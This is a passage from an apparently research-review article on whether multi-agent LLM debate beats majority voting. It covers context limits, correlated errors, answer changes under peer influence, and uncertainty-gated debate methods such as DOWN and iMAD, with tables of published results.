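| No messages (vote) | 2,178 | 49.8 | none |
| 3 | 1,538 | 49.4 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 898 | 46.7 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 578 | 36.8 | 17.6 |
| 7 | 258 | 6.2 | impossible |

The main result, in the last column, is that debate can beat a vote among the same number of agents only if reading peers' answers raises the accuracy an agent could reach with unlimited context, and by enough to make up for the context those answers take up. This loss of context is trivial in a small team, but in a large team with a small context window, it is too great for any argument to make up for.

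Larger votes also have diminishing returns, because agents share mistakes. In the model, if the correlation between their errors is r, n agents are equivalent to n ÷ (1 + r(n − 1)) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, five agents are equivalent to 2.3 independent ones, and no team is equivalent to more than 3.3. Meanwhile, each added debater increases the amount of text to read.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the change in the ceiling directly by giving agents ample room and comparing their accuracy with and without one peer's answer to read. Reading a peer's answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 2.0 points on GSM8K and 3.8 on MMLU-Pro, but raised Falcon3-7B's by 2.3 and 4.1 points on the same benchmarks.

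Despite Falcon's improvement, voting matched or beat its debates on MMLU-Pro in 48 of 49 combinations of window and team size. This is likely because reading a peer makes individual agents more accurate partly by making them agree, and a vote can correct little when the agents already agree. The condition in the last column of the table is thus necessary but not sufficient for debate to beat voting.

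Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 combinations across five language models and four tests. Voting was significantly better in 57% and debate in 0.5%, with no clear difference in the rest. These figures depend heavily on the windows, which ranged from 1,200 to 6,500 tokens. At 1,200 tokens, voting led by an average of 42 points because many debaters had almost no room to write. For Qwen on GSM8K, the gap was under one point at 6,000 tokens and stayed within random variation up to 32,000.

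That pattern fits the theory, which predicts that voting's advantage should disappear when windows have ample room. It would be evidence against the theory if debate clearly and repeatedly beat voting in tight windows without raising the ceiling, or if voting kept a large advantage in ample windows when reading did not harm individual agents.

The theory is less relevant to models with very large context windows, where several short messages hardly reduce the room to reason. Reading the messages still costs money and time, and the same money could pay for more samples. Models that write thousands of tokens before answering could still reach the limit, since their peers' messages may be just as long. Nguyen and colleagues tested models of at most 12 billion parameters, whose solutions typically took a few hundred tokens.

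They also left out debates in which agents bring in outside text, such as a retrieved document. A peer that has read a relevant source could raise the ceiling much further, and its message might then justify the tokens it uses.

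## What happens to answers during a debate

If agents correct ten answers during a debate and spoil ten others, the final accuracy is the same as if they had revised nothing. Researchers therefore record every agent's answer after every round and sort the revisions. A *corrective change* goes from wrong to right, and a *harmful change* goes from right to wrong. Many revisions only replace one wrong answer with another.

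These counts don't measure the influence of peers on their own, because agents also change answers when a researcher simply asks again. Hao and colleagues separated the two effects on the questions that had divided their five GPT-4o copies. They sorted each agent's response to each question by the least information that was enough to change it:

| What was enough to change the answer | Corrective | Harmful | Wrong to wrong |
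|---|---|---|---|
| Asking again | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Showing peers' answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Showing peers' answers and reasoning | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Asking again accounts for 57% of these changes and has the highest ratio of corrections to errors. The comparison is slightly biased against peer influence, because the agents that kept their answers when asked again were already right more often and so had fewer answers to correct. The effect of asking again also depends heavily on the model. On the same test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when asked again, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

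Among agents that were wrong and kept their answer when asked again, 49% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11% faced a majority of peers who were right. Hao and colleagues also showed agents constructed sets of four peer answers. Accuracy was 5.6% when none of the four was right and rose only to 14.0% with one right answer, but it reached 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

Agents did not go only by how many peers supported an answer, however. With equal support for their own first answer, they adopted a peer's right answer 33% of the time and a peer's wrong answer 24% of the time. Adding the peers' reasoning raised these rates to 40% and 32% but didn't widen the gap between them.

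### Why extra corrections may not change the vote

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, agents changed their answers from wrong to right in 7.6% of agent-problem pairs and from right to wrong in 4.0%. Yet their debates did no better than votes over the same number of answers. Both results are possible because most changes may occur on questions where they don't affect the outcome of the vote.

Suppose three agents answer 100 questions. On 23 questions, two agents are right and one is wrong. On another 12, two agents share a wrong answer and one is right. If the lone agent always adopts the majority answer, the debate produces 23 corrective changes and 12 harmful ones, or 7.7% and 4.0% of the 300 answers. The agents' average accuracy rises by 3.7 percentage points, but the majority vote doesn't change on any question.

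The GPT-4o experiment had a similar result. On the disputed questions, individual accuracy was 42.2% after agents reconsidered alone and 45.9% after they read their peers' reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading peers' reasoning corrected 107 group votes and made 107 others wrong.

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed-model teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities during debate, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical agents. One possible reason is that a wrong majority in a mixed team may be two weak models outvoting a strong one.

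The 63.7% figure overstates the benefit of debate because it leaves out the correct majorities that debate overturned. In the test of ten mixed teams over several rounds, the opening votes were wrong on 15.4% of questions. Correcting 63.7% of those errors without overturning any correct votes would have raised accuracy by almost ten points, but two exchanges raised it by only 2.8. The 63.7% figure may cover a different set of teams, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the debates also changed many right answers to wrong ones.

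Nearly all of that gain came in the first exchange, when teams of only weak models improved most, from 61.5% to 74.2%. These teams lost part of that improvement in later rounds. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) also found that accuracy levelled off or fluctuated with further rounds, while adding agents generally helped. In a pilot test in *When Order Matters* (2026), however, accuracy kept improving until about the fourth round. The test used only 50 GPQA-Diamond questions, with agents speaking in turn, but hard questions may leave more for later rounds to correct.

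Answers from long debates are less likely to be right. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), debates that ended after one round reached the right answer about 82% of the time, compared with 46% for longer ones. Hard questions probably cause both the long debates and the errors, so this doesn't show that stopping earlier would have helped.

### Debates that lower accuracy

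Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that answers changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They formed ten teams of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which are small models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o-mini was the strongest of the three and Mistral the weakest. Each team answered 100 questions per dataset, and the researchers repeated the test with five random seeds. The table gives the percentage of right answers in the opening vote and in the vote after two rounds of debate.

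| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
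| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Debate lowered the score of every team on CommonsenseQA and of seven teams on MMLU, by an average of 3.4 points on each test. On GSM8K, six teams improved and the average barely changed. This fits the idea that agents can check a peer's arithmetic more easily than its factual claims.

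Wynn and colleagues conclude that weaker agents can make stronger ones perform worse, even when the stronger ones are in the majority. The best example is the team of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent, which lost 6.8 to 8.2 points on each dataset. But three Llama agents lost 3.4 to 4.4 points without a weaker peer, so the Mistral agent accounts for only about half of the loss. When two GPT agents debated with one weaker agent, no score changed by more than 2.2 points, which is within the range likely to occur by chance.

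Unreadable answers may explain some of the largest falls. Three Mistral agents scored 24.4% on MMLU after debate, about what random guessing among four options would score. A later version of the same model scored 60% on MMLU in the debates in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. There was also no condition in which agents revised their answers alone, so nobody knows how many of the harmful changes were caused by peers.

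The records of individual agents do point to social influence. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it, and harmful changes became more common in the second round. Wynn and colleagues tried to counter this by telling agents they would receive a payoff for each right answer. A payoff doesn't help an agent that can't tell which answer is right, and the instruction did not significantly reduce harmful changes. In many cases there were more of them.

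*HCP-MAD* (2026) reports an even worse result for ordinary debate on MMLU, with 14.9% harmful changes and 6.1% corrective ones, which lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 72.9%. The paper proposes a rival method and uses ordinary debate as its baseline, which may not have been well tuned. The rival method made 1.1% harmful changes and 6.4% corrective ones, so it differed from ordinary debate mainly in how rarely agents abandoned right answers.

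Bertalanič and Fortuna found similar losses on a harder version of GSM8K. They looked at 100 cases in which a team of ten Ministral agents succeeded through self-correction but failed through debate. In 96 of them, at least one debater had the right answer in the first round, and in 56 a majority had it. Cut-off answers distorted this model's results on MMLU and may have contributed to these failures too.

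### When agents make up their minds

Agents often settle on a new answer before they write any reasoning, although their written revisions usually look as if they weighed the arguments and then chose. Batra and colleagues tested this by interrupting agents after they had read their peers' messages but before they had written any reasoning, and making them answer. Among Qwen3.5-9B agents that went on to change their answer, 65% had already settled on the new one at that point, compared with 22% when agents revised without seeing peers' messages. The gap was smaller for a Llama model (52% and 35%) and large again for a Gemma model (49% and 13%).

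The explanation that follows such a choice is therefore poor evidence of how the agent made it. The agent may still have considered the arguments, since a model can process an argument while reading it. In the same experiments, the peers' reasoning influenced agents more than the peers' answers alone did.

Agents are also influenced by who is speaking. Batra and colleagues found that a peer's stated track record affected agents more than its professional status did, which is reasonable if the track record is accurate. Other cues lack this justification. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models were more likely to adopt a wrong consensus when the researchers presented the peers as members of the model's own group, and less likely when they presented them as members of another group.

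### Logic puzzles as a controlled test

Factual questions make it hard to see why an agent changed its answer, because the relevant knowledge is hidden inside the model. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) instead used logic puzzles whose text contains everything needed to solve them. Agents use the characters' statements to work out who is a knight, a knave or a spy. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies can do either. The agents debate one character at a time and may revise their answer after each discussion.

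The share of puzzles that teams solved completely rose from 17% to 69% with four characters, and from 3% to 36% with eight. However, the procedure gave agents many more chances to reason, and no control gave them those chances without debate. When the agents failed to agree on a character, a supervisor model such as GPT-5 could decide, and its decisions may have added to the gain.

Wu and colleagues then changed one feature of the debate at a time and estimated how each was related to the final share of correct roles:

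- **Initial ability** mattered most. A team that started ten points higher finished about six points higher, other things being equal.
- **Team size** appeared to help, by 6.6 points per agent. But the researchers enlarged teams by adding the strongest model, so the estimate mixes size with ability.
- **Early disagreement** went with a final score 8.5 points higher. The supervisor may explain part of this, since it decided the cases that remained split.
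- **The order of discussion, a second pass through the puzzle and visible confidence ratings** had no statistically significant effect.

Wu and colleagues also name diversity as a main cause of success. Their evidence is that a team of three different strong models did modestly better than three copies of GPT-5-nano. But the mixed team included Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, so it could have done better because its members were stronger rather than because they were different.

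When they belonged to a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash agents corrected themselves in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5-mini agents in 30.0%, but agents using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6%. These corrections were rare, but they had the strongest link with final accuracy, as one would expect when a vote decides the outcome. Strong models can therefore sometimes resist a wrong consensus when they can check it, though results from these puzzles provide little evidence about factual recall.

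### Opinions that hardly move

Agents kept nearly all their answers in the debates Qian ran on 50 opinion questions, such as whether university matters more for boys than for girls. The models were three versions of GPT-5.6 and two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Before each turn, the agent received a friendly, neutral or hostile instruction. It then replied to a peer, rated its agreement with the peer's message and restated its own answer.

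The instructions greatly changed the tone of the debate. Agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies after friendly instructions, depending on the team, and in 10% to 19% after hostile ones. Still, Qian found that agents chose the same option in their first and last answers in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases.

Stronger opposition made little difference. When Qian secretly told one agent to attack the other's main conclusion, the agent under attack changed its option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the normal debates. After criticism from a peer, Qwen usually went from completely agreeing with its own earlier statement to mostly agreeing with it, but still chose the same option.

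This is evidence that agents keep their answers, but not that those answers are accurate. Without right answers, the experiment can't show whether an agent that kept its answer was sensibly resisting a bad argument or stubbornly ignoring a good one. An unchanged answer may not show resistance at all. Under neutral instructions, agents strongly agreed with 65% to 92% of the messages they received, so many debates probably gave them little to dispute.

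Restating an answer may also make a model less likely to change it. On average, Qwen gave its eventual answer a probability of 46% before answering and 93% once that answer was part of the text it was reading. GPT-4o changed its answers much more often in the experiment by Hao and colleagues, but that experiment selected questions on which copies of the model had already disagreed. How often agents change their answers depends heavily on which questions the researcher chooses.

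### Shared errors and false confirmation

Language models often make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who worked separately and are unlikely to make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

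Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Some of this overlap may come from faulty answer keys. If the recorded answer is wrong, two models that both choose the true answer count as sharing an error. That would affect accurate models most.

A small calculation shows why shared errors matter most on uncertain questions. Suppose two models answer a four-option question and each is right 40% of the time, independently of the other. Both are right 16% of the time and both are wrong 36% of the time. If they choose wrong options at random, a third of those double errors match, and an answer they agree on is right with probability

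0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.36 × 0.33) = 57%.

If 60% of the double errors match, the probability is

0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.36 × 0.60) = 43%.

Agreement then raises confidence by only three points over a single model's answer. In practice, models also tend to be wrong on the same questions, so their agreement is even weaker evidence.

Models can share more of their errors on specialised factual questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so most of the questions the vote got wrong had been answered correctly by at least one model.

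*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that when every model is wrong, no method that picks one of their answers can succeed. A debate can in principle still succeed by producing a new, correct answer, though this is less likely for a fact that no agent recalls than for a calculation.

Debate adds to the problem because agents that copy one another agree more often without their agreement being more reliable. Batra and colleagues found that unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more frequent after debate than after the same number of rounds of solitary revision. Debate improved accuracy over voting by only about one percentage point in two of their three models, and by less in the third. Users who treat unanimity as a sign of certainty could therefore be misled more often, even though the answers are slightly better on average.

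### Selective revision

A good debater needs to accept corrections and reject bad advice. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, measured both abilities in ten models with 600 multiple-choice questions. After a right answer, a simulated user suggested a wrong option. After a wrong answer, the user suggested the right one. The difference between the two rates of acceptance is the model's *selectivity*. The table shows six of the models:

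| Model | Accepted the right suggestion (%) | Accepted the wrong suggestion (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.9 | 8.3 | 71.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0 | 4.7 | 54.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.8 | 47.6 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.6 | 3.9 | 27.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 35.8 | 49.9 | −14.1 |

Models with similar accuracy can respond very differently to suggestions. SmolLM3 and Gemma3 both answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly at first, but SmolLM3 accepted every suggestion, while Gemma3 accepted wrong ones more readily than right ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted almost every correction but also abandoned nearly half of its correct answers. In a debate, it would easily adopt and spread a peer's error, whereas GPT-4o-mini would often ignore a peer's correction.

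The suggestions came from a user and included no argument, so the rates may not carry over to debates between agents. Nee and colleagues reanalysed existing records from seven models and found that these models also shared many errors. They estimated that the seven were equivalent to about 2.6 independent models. An unweighted vote scored 88.6%, below the 95.3% of the best single model, but a vote weighted by each model's past reliability scored 96.2%.

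A model can be highly selective without recognising the truth. Models are usually less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so they may accept more suggestions of any kind on the questions they got wrong. This could also explain why the GPT-4o agents adopted right answers from peers more often than wrong ones. Researchers could test this by suggesting a different wrong option to models that are already wrong. If the models accepted it as readily as the right answer, their selectivity would reflect only a lack of confidence.

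## Tests that sort questions by uncertainty

An average over a whole test can hide a benefit that exists on only some of the questions. If debate added ten points on the tenth of questions where a model is uncertain, and nothing elsewhere, the total would rise by one point, which most of the experiments described so far could not have detected. Du and colleagues observed that copies of a model disagree on facts the model is unsure of and then usually settle on better answers, which suggests that debate helps mainly on uncertain questions. To test this, researchers have to sort questions by uncertainty and measure debate's effect in each group. Several have tried, but most compare debate with a single answer or with a weak vote.

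### A fair test

A fair test measures the model's uncertainty about each question before any agent reads another's answer. It then splits the questions into groups and compares debate with an equal-cost vote in each. The result of interest is the difference between two gaps:

extra gain = (debate − vote, on uncertain questions) − (debate − vote, on the other questions)

Comparing debate with a vote is essential here because single answers are wrong most often on uncertain questions, so any procedure that makes a second attempt has more errors to correct. Debate's lead over a single answer will therefore tend to be larger on these questions even if the agents learn nothing from one another.

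Such a test also needs many questions. Suppose it has 300, split into equal halves, and debate and voting differ on 15% of them. The standard error of the accuracy gap between debate and voting is about √(0.15/150) = 3.2 points in each half, and 4.5 points for the difference between the halves. Debate's gain in one half would therefore have to exceed its gain in the other by about nine points to be distinguishable from chance. Several of the tests below have only 200 to 300 questions.

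The GPT-4o experiment by Hao and colleagues comes close to this design, because they ran the exchange only on questions on which the copies had disagreed. The copies did no better after the exchange than after reconsidering alone. The experiment doesn't show whether the result was different for questions with a wider spread of answers.

### How the measure changes the verdict

Answer spread, stated confidence and token probability can each identify different questions as uncertain. Sorting by answer spread classifies shared misconceptions as certain, along with the facts the model most reliably gets right.

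Stated confidence has a different weakness in that it is high for almost every question. In *iMAD*, Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026) plotted the confidence scores models gave for right and wrong answers. The scores clustered near the top of the scale, and wrong answers sometimes received higher scores than right ones. If a model rates most answers at 90% or 95%, small differences in how it phrases its rating determine which answers fall in the "unsure" half.

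Token probability as a measure of uncertainty depends heavily on which tokens are included. *Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) averages the probability over the whole response, including the explanation. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, of which 99 have a probability of 0.95 and the one that states the fact has a probability of 0.30. The average is 0.944. If the probability of the fact token had also been 0.95, the average would have been 0.950, so the model's doubt about the fact barely changes the result.

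*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* avoids this by taking the lowest probability among the tokens of the final answer, which would be 0.30 in the example. On 500 competition mathematics problems, answered twice by each of two models, accuracy was 85.5% when this figure was at least 0.99 and 50.9% when it was below 0.50. Low values clearly mark riskier answers, but about one in seven of the most confident answers was still wrong. The measure may work less well for names and dates, because a model can split its probability between "5 May" and "May 5", which lowers the figure even though both give the same day.

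An invented example shows how two measures of uncertainty can lead to opposite conclusions about the same debates. A model answers six questions five times each and states its confidence. The researcher records whether a vote and a debate each gave the right answer.

| Question | Split of five answers | Spread (bits) | Stated confidence | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2–2–1 | 1.52 | 95% | wrong | right |
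| B | 3–2 | 0.97 | 90% | wrong | right |
| C | 3–1–1 | 1.37 | 60% | right | right |
| D | 5–0 | 0 | 70% | right | wrong |
| E | 5–0 | 0 | 65% | wrong | wrong |
| F | 5–0 | 0 | 95% | right | right |

Sorting by spread makes A, B and C the uncertain questions. Debate gets all three right and the vote gets one, while on the other three questions debate loses one answer that the vote got right. The researcher concludes that debate helps when the model is uncertain. Sorting by stated confidence instead makes C, D and E the uncertain questions. Debate loses one answer there, and both of its gains are on questions where the model stated high confidence, so the researcher would reach the opposite conclusion. A claim that debate helps on uncertain questions therefore needs to specify how uncertainty was measured.

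### Errors that create a false pattern

Many designs use the same samples to select the uncertain questions and to score the vote. This makes the vote look bad on exactly the questions that the researcher labels uncertain. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question half the time and each of two wrong answers a quarter of the time. A researcher takes three samples and breaks ties at random:

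| What the three samples do | How often | Score of the vote on these samples | Score of a fresh three-sample vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 15.6% | 80% | 56% |
| Two agree | 65.6% | 57% | 56% |
| All differ | 18.8% | 33% | 56% |

Every row uses the same question, and the sampled answers differ only by chance. A "debate" that only took three fresh samples would appear to add 23 points when the original samples differed and subtract 24 when they agreed. This is regression to the mean. The effect is smaller in a real test, because some questions divide the samples every time, but it always makes debate look better on the questions with more disagreement. Sorting the questions with one set of samples and scoring the vote on another corrects for this.

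Setting the threshold for "uncertain" on the test data causes a milder problem. The threshold that scores best may do so partly by luck, which can inflate the reported accuracy, as it can for tuned debates. If three thresholds were equally good and each score had an independent random error of one point, the best score would overstate the true accuracy by 0.85 points on average. The real bias is usually smaller because scores for neighbouring thresholds share most of their questions, but it can still matter because many of the gains reported for selective methods are only a point or two.

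### Safe questions and useful questions

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) compares debate with a vote at each level of answer spread. The study used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, on 300 questions from MuSiQue. These questions require combining facts from several supplied passages, so the test is closer to reading comprehension than to recall.

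Each method was limited to 960 tokens per question. The vote used three samples. In the debate, two agents each wrote an answer, a rebuttal and a closing statement, and then a moderator chose the final answer. Over all 300 questions, debate scored 43.7% and the vote 40.3% with Llama, while with Ministral debate scored 47.0% and the vote 49.0%.

The table sorts Llama's results by how much the three samples agreed. The last two columns give the published count of corrected answers as a share of wrong votes and the published count of spoiled answers as a share of right votes.

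| Samples | Questions | Vote right | Debate right | Wrong votes that debate corrected | Right votes that debate spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 52% | 51% | 17 of 61 (28%) | 18 of 66 (27%) |
| Two agree | 99 | 43% | 40% | 14 of 56 (25%) | 17 of 43 (40%) |
| All differ | 74 | 16% | 35% | 16 of 62 (26%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |

Debate gained 14 questions when all three samples differed and lost four on the rest. With Ministral, it gained five in the first group and lost 11 in the second. At first sight, these results strongly support the idea that debate helps when a model is unsure.

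However, debate corrected about a quarter of Llama's wrong votes at every level of spread. For Ministral, the rates were 20%, 15% and 19%. Debate was no better at correcting errors on uncertain questions than on certain ones. It helped more on uncertain questions because there were more errors to correct and few right answers to lose.

Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi reach a related conclusion, that high spread shows where debate is safe, but not where it is needed. But debate spoiled few answers in the last row mainly because only 12 were right to begin with. When Ministral's samples all differed, its vote was right on about 18 questions, and debate spoiled nine of those answers.

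The comparison also contains the sampling error described above, because the same three samples define the groups and supply the vote. When all three differ, the "vote" is just one of the three answers. More samples might have broken many of those ties. With Llama, debate cost about 2.4 times as much per question as the vote, so the same money would have paid for roughly seven samples. Without a comparison to a seven-sample vote, the 14-question gain could come largely from answering again.

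Using debate only when all three samples differ scored 45.0% with Llama and 50.7% with Ministral. These scores are 1.3 and 1.7 points higher than the best single method for each model, but both confidence intervals for the difference include zero. Picking whichever of the two methods was right on each question would have scored 56.0% and 58.0%. Those figures overstate what any rule could achieve, because even two runs of the same method would succeed on different questions by chance.

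A spread-based rule can't find unanimous errors. According to the abstract, 66% of the cases in which debate helped Llama followed a unanimous wrong vote, but the counts in the body of the paper give 17 of 47, or 36%. The larger figure includes two-to-one splits. Even by the smaller figure, more than a third of debate's corrections were on questions that looked completely certain.

The researchers tried to find these cases by asking Llama for one reason why its unanimous answer might be wrong, and then whether it would change the answer. Llama changed all 127 answers, including the 66 that were right, so its responses didn't help identify which questions needed a debate. The wording may have pushed it to change its answers. The researchers didn't test asking for a reason the answer might be right.

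### Debating only when a signal calls for it

Several methods start with one answer and begin a debate only if some signal suggests doubt. They can save money, improve accuracy, or both, but the evidence for savings is much stronger. A method that skips most debates is almost certain to be cheaper. To show that it also picks the right questions to debate, researchers have to compare it with a vote and with other ways of answering the selected questions again.

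#### Debate Only When Necessary

DOWN, a method by Eo and colleagues, accepts the first answer if its average token probability exceeds a threshold. For models whose token probabilities aren't available, it uses the model's stated confidence instead. If the score doesn't exceed the threshold, three agents debate, and each sees the others' answers and confidence scores. The researchers tested five models on MuSR, which consists of reasoning problems written as stories, such as murder mysteries, and on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require the model to recall and combine unstated facts. The figures below are averages over the five models.

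| Method | MuSR accuracy | MuSR calls | StrategyQA accuracy | StrategyQA calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 52.8% | 1 | 75.1% | 1 |
| Vote over nine answers | 53.1% | 9 | 74.8% | 9 |
| Debate on every question | 53.3% | 6 | 76.0% | 6 |
| DOWN | 54.7% | 1.4 | 76.1% | 2.3 |

The saving is large. DOWN made about a quarter as many model calls as full debate on MuSR and well under half as many on StrategyQA, without losing accuracy on average. (A call in a debate reads more text than a single answer does, so calls are only a rough guide to tokens.)

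The evidence for better accuracy is weak, as Llama-3.3-70B's result on StrategyQA shows. The model averaged 1.07 calls per question, and a debate takes six, so only three of the 229 questions went to debate. DOWN answered 189 questions correctly, while the single-answer baseline answered 184. The three debates can explain at most three of the five extra correct answers, so at least two must have another cause, perhaps a difference in the prompt or ordinary variation between runs.

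A test with Llama 3.1 8B on StrategyQA isolates the effect of choosing when to debate. Never debating and always debating both scored 70.74%, while DOWN scored 71.18%, which is one more correct answer. Debating selectively used less than half as many calls as always debating. When the agents couldn't see one another's confidence scores, accuracy fell to 68.12%.

The nine-sample vote may also be weaker than it should be, because Eo and colleagues report a sampling temperature of 0, at which a model gives nearly the same response every time, and mention no exception for the vote. They also chose the threshold from 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 using a formula that rewards both accuracy and skipping debates, and they don't mention using separate questions to make that choice. In the StrategyQA test, the threshold above the chosen one scored slightly higher, so the formula didn't simply select the highest-scoring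 threshold.

Fan and colleagues tested DOWN with a fixed threshold of 0.8 and a different form of debate. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, full debate scored 5.3 points higher than a single answer. DOWN scored 2.6 points higher than a single answer and used 71% fewer tokens than full debate. Fan and colleagues developed a rival method, but their result suggests that an untuned threshold can save most of the tokens while giving up about half of the gain.

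#### iMAD

In Fan and colleagues' method, one agent answers the question, argues for an alternative and states its confidence in both. Software extracts 41 features from the text, such as hedging words, sentence complexity and the type of question. A small neural network uses these features and the stated confidence to determine whether to start a debate. The researchers trained the network on two datasets outside the six used for testing, which avoids fitting the threshold to the test questions.

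The main experiments used Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table covers the three text-only test sets and omits the three that involve images. Each cell gives accuracy, then tokens per question.

| Method | MedQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 76.6%, 653 | 86.8%, 764 | 71.3%, 618 |
| Vote over five answers | 77.3%, 3,482 | 88.2%, 3,772 | 74.5%, 3,622 |
| Debate on every question | 81.9%, 4,034 | 89.5%, 3,348 | 76.4%, 3,446 |
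| iMAD | 82.0%, 1,300 | 89.2%, 1,010 | 84.8%, 1,025 |

iMAD used about 70% fewer tokens than full debate on these tests and matched its accuracy on the two knowledge tests. The paper's headline figures are up to 92% fewer tokens and up to 13.5 points more accuracy, but they come from different comparisons. The token saving is relative to a much more expensive form of debate with five agents, and the accuracy gain is relative to a single answer on GSM8K.

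The researchers also report what debate would have done on the questions that iMAD skipped, which makes a direct test of the sorting possible:

| Test | Share sent to debate | Accuracy there before debate | Accuracy there after debate | Effect debate would have had on the skipped questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 13.5% | 40% | 80% | −0.1 points |
| MMLU | 7.5% | 48% | 79% | +0.3 points |
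| GSM8K | 21.9% | 14% | 75% | −8.4 points |

On MedQA, almost all of the benefit of debate came from fewer than one question in seven. This is the clearest evidence that a signal can be used to find questions where debate does better than a single answer.

The table doesn't show that those questions needed a debate. The researchers trained the network on labels for whether the first answer was right, so it mainly predicts errors. A vote or having the model recheck its answer might have corrected many of the same errors, but the researchers report no such comparison on the selected questions. The five-sample vote did poorly overall, but its five answers would have been nearly identical if it used the researchers' default temperature of 0.

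The GSM8K result is also hard to trust. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 71.3% alone on these grade-school mathematics problems, while Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, scored 93% alone in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. The 512-token response limit may have cut off some solutions. If so, part of the 13.5-point gain comes from having another chance to finish the calculation.

iMAD often skipped debates that would have corrected a wrong answer, especially on factual questions. Full debate would have corrected 6.9% of all MMLU answers, and iMAD missed about half of those corrections. It missed 40% of the possible corrections on MedQA and 15% on GSM8K. Fan and colleagues explain that many MMLU questions are short and factual, and that the model's wrong answers to them sound fluent and confident. The signal therefore worked worst where the text showed the fewest signs of doubt, and hallucinated answers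 typically show few.

#### A leader that asks for help

*Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* has a lead agent answer the question. If the token probabilities of its answer suggest doubt, a critic criticizes the solution and the leader revises it. If the doubt persists, a helper and then an expert may join. They are told not to give the final answer, so the procedure is more like a consultation than a debate between equals.

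On the 500 mathematics problems, this method scored 87.2% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a seven-sample vote scored 86.4% and used almost five times as many tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, the method scored 65.2% and the vote scored 62.7%, a difference of five questions out of 198. The reduction in tokens is convincing, but the differences in score are too small to establish that the method is more accurate.

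*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* tests a system that uses interaction only on uncertain questions, so any gain or loss relative to a single answer must come from those questions. The paper nevertheless presents the fact that the whole gain comes from them as proof that interaction helps in uncertain cases.

Comparing thresholds is more informative. With GPT-4.1-mini, loosening the threshold doubled the share of mathematics problems that triggered interaction, from 21.4% to 42.8%. Accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.1%, a gain of five problems, so interaction helped little on the additional, less uncertain problems. Part of that gain may be noise, since accuracy did not rise steadily across the thresholds in between.

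### Harder questions

If debate needs uncertainty to be useful, it might do better on harder tests. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* found no lasting advantage for debate on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest test in the study. Debate led the vote by four points in a pilot with seven models, but that lead disappeared once the researchers corrected the faulty token limit described earlier and tested all 23 models.

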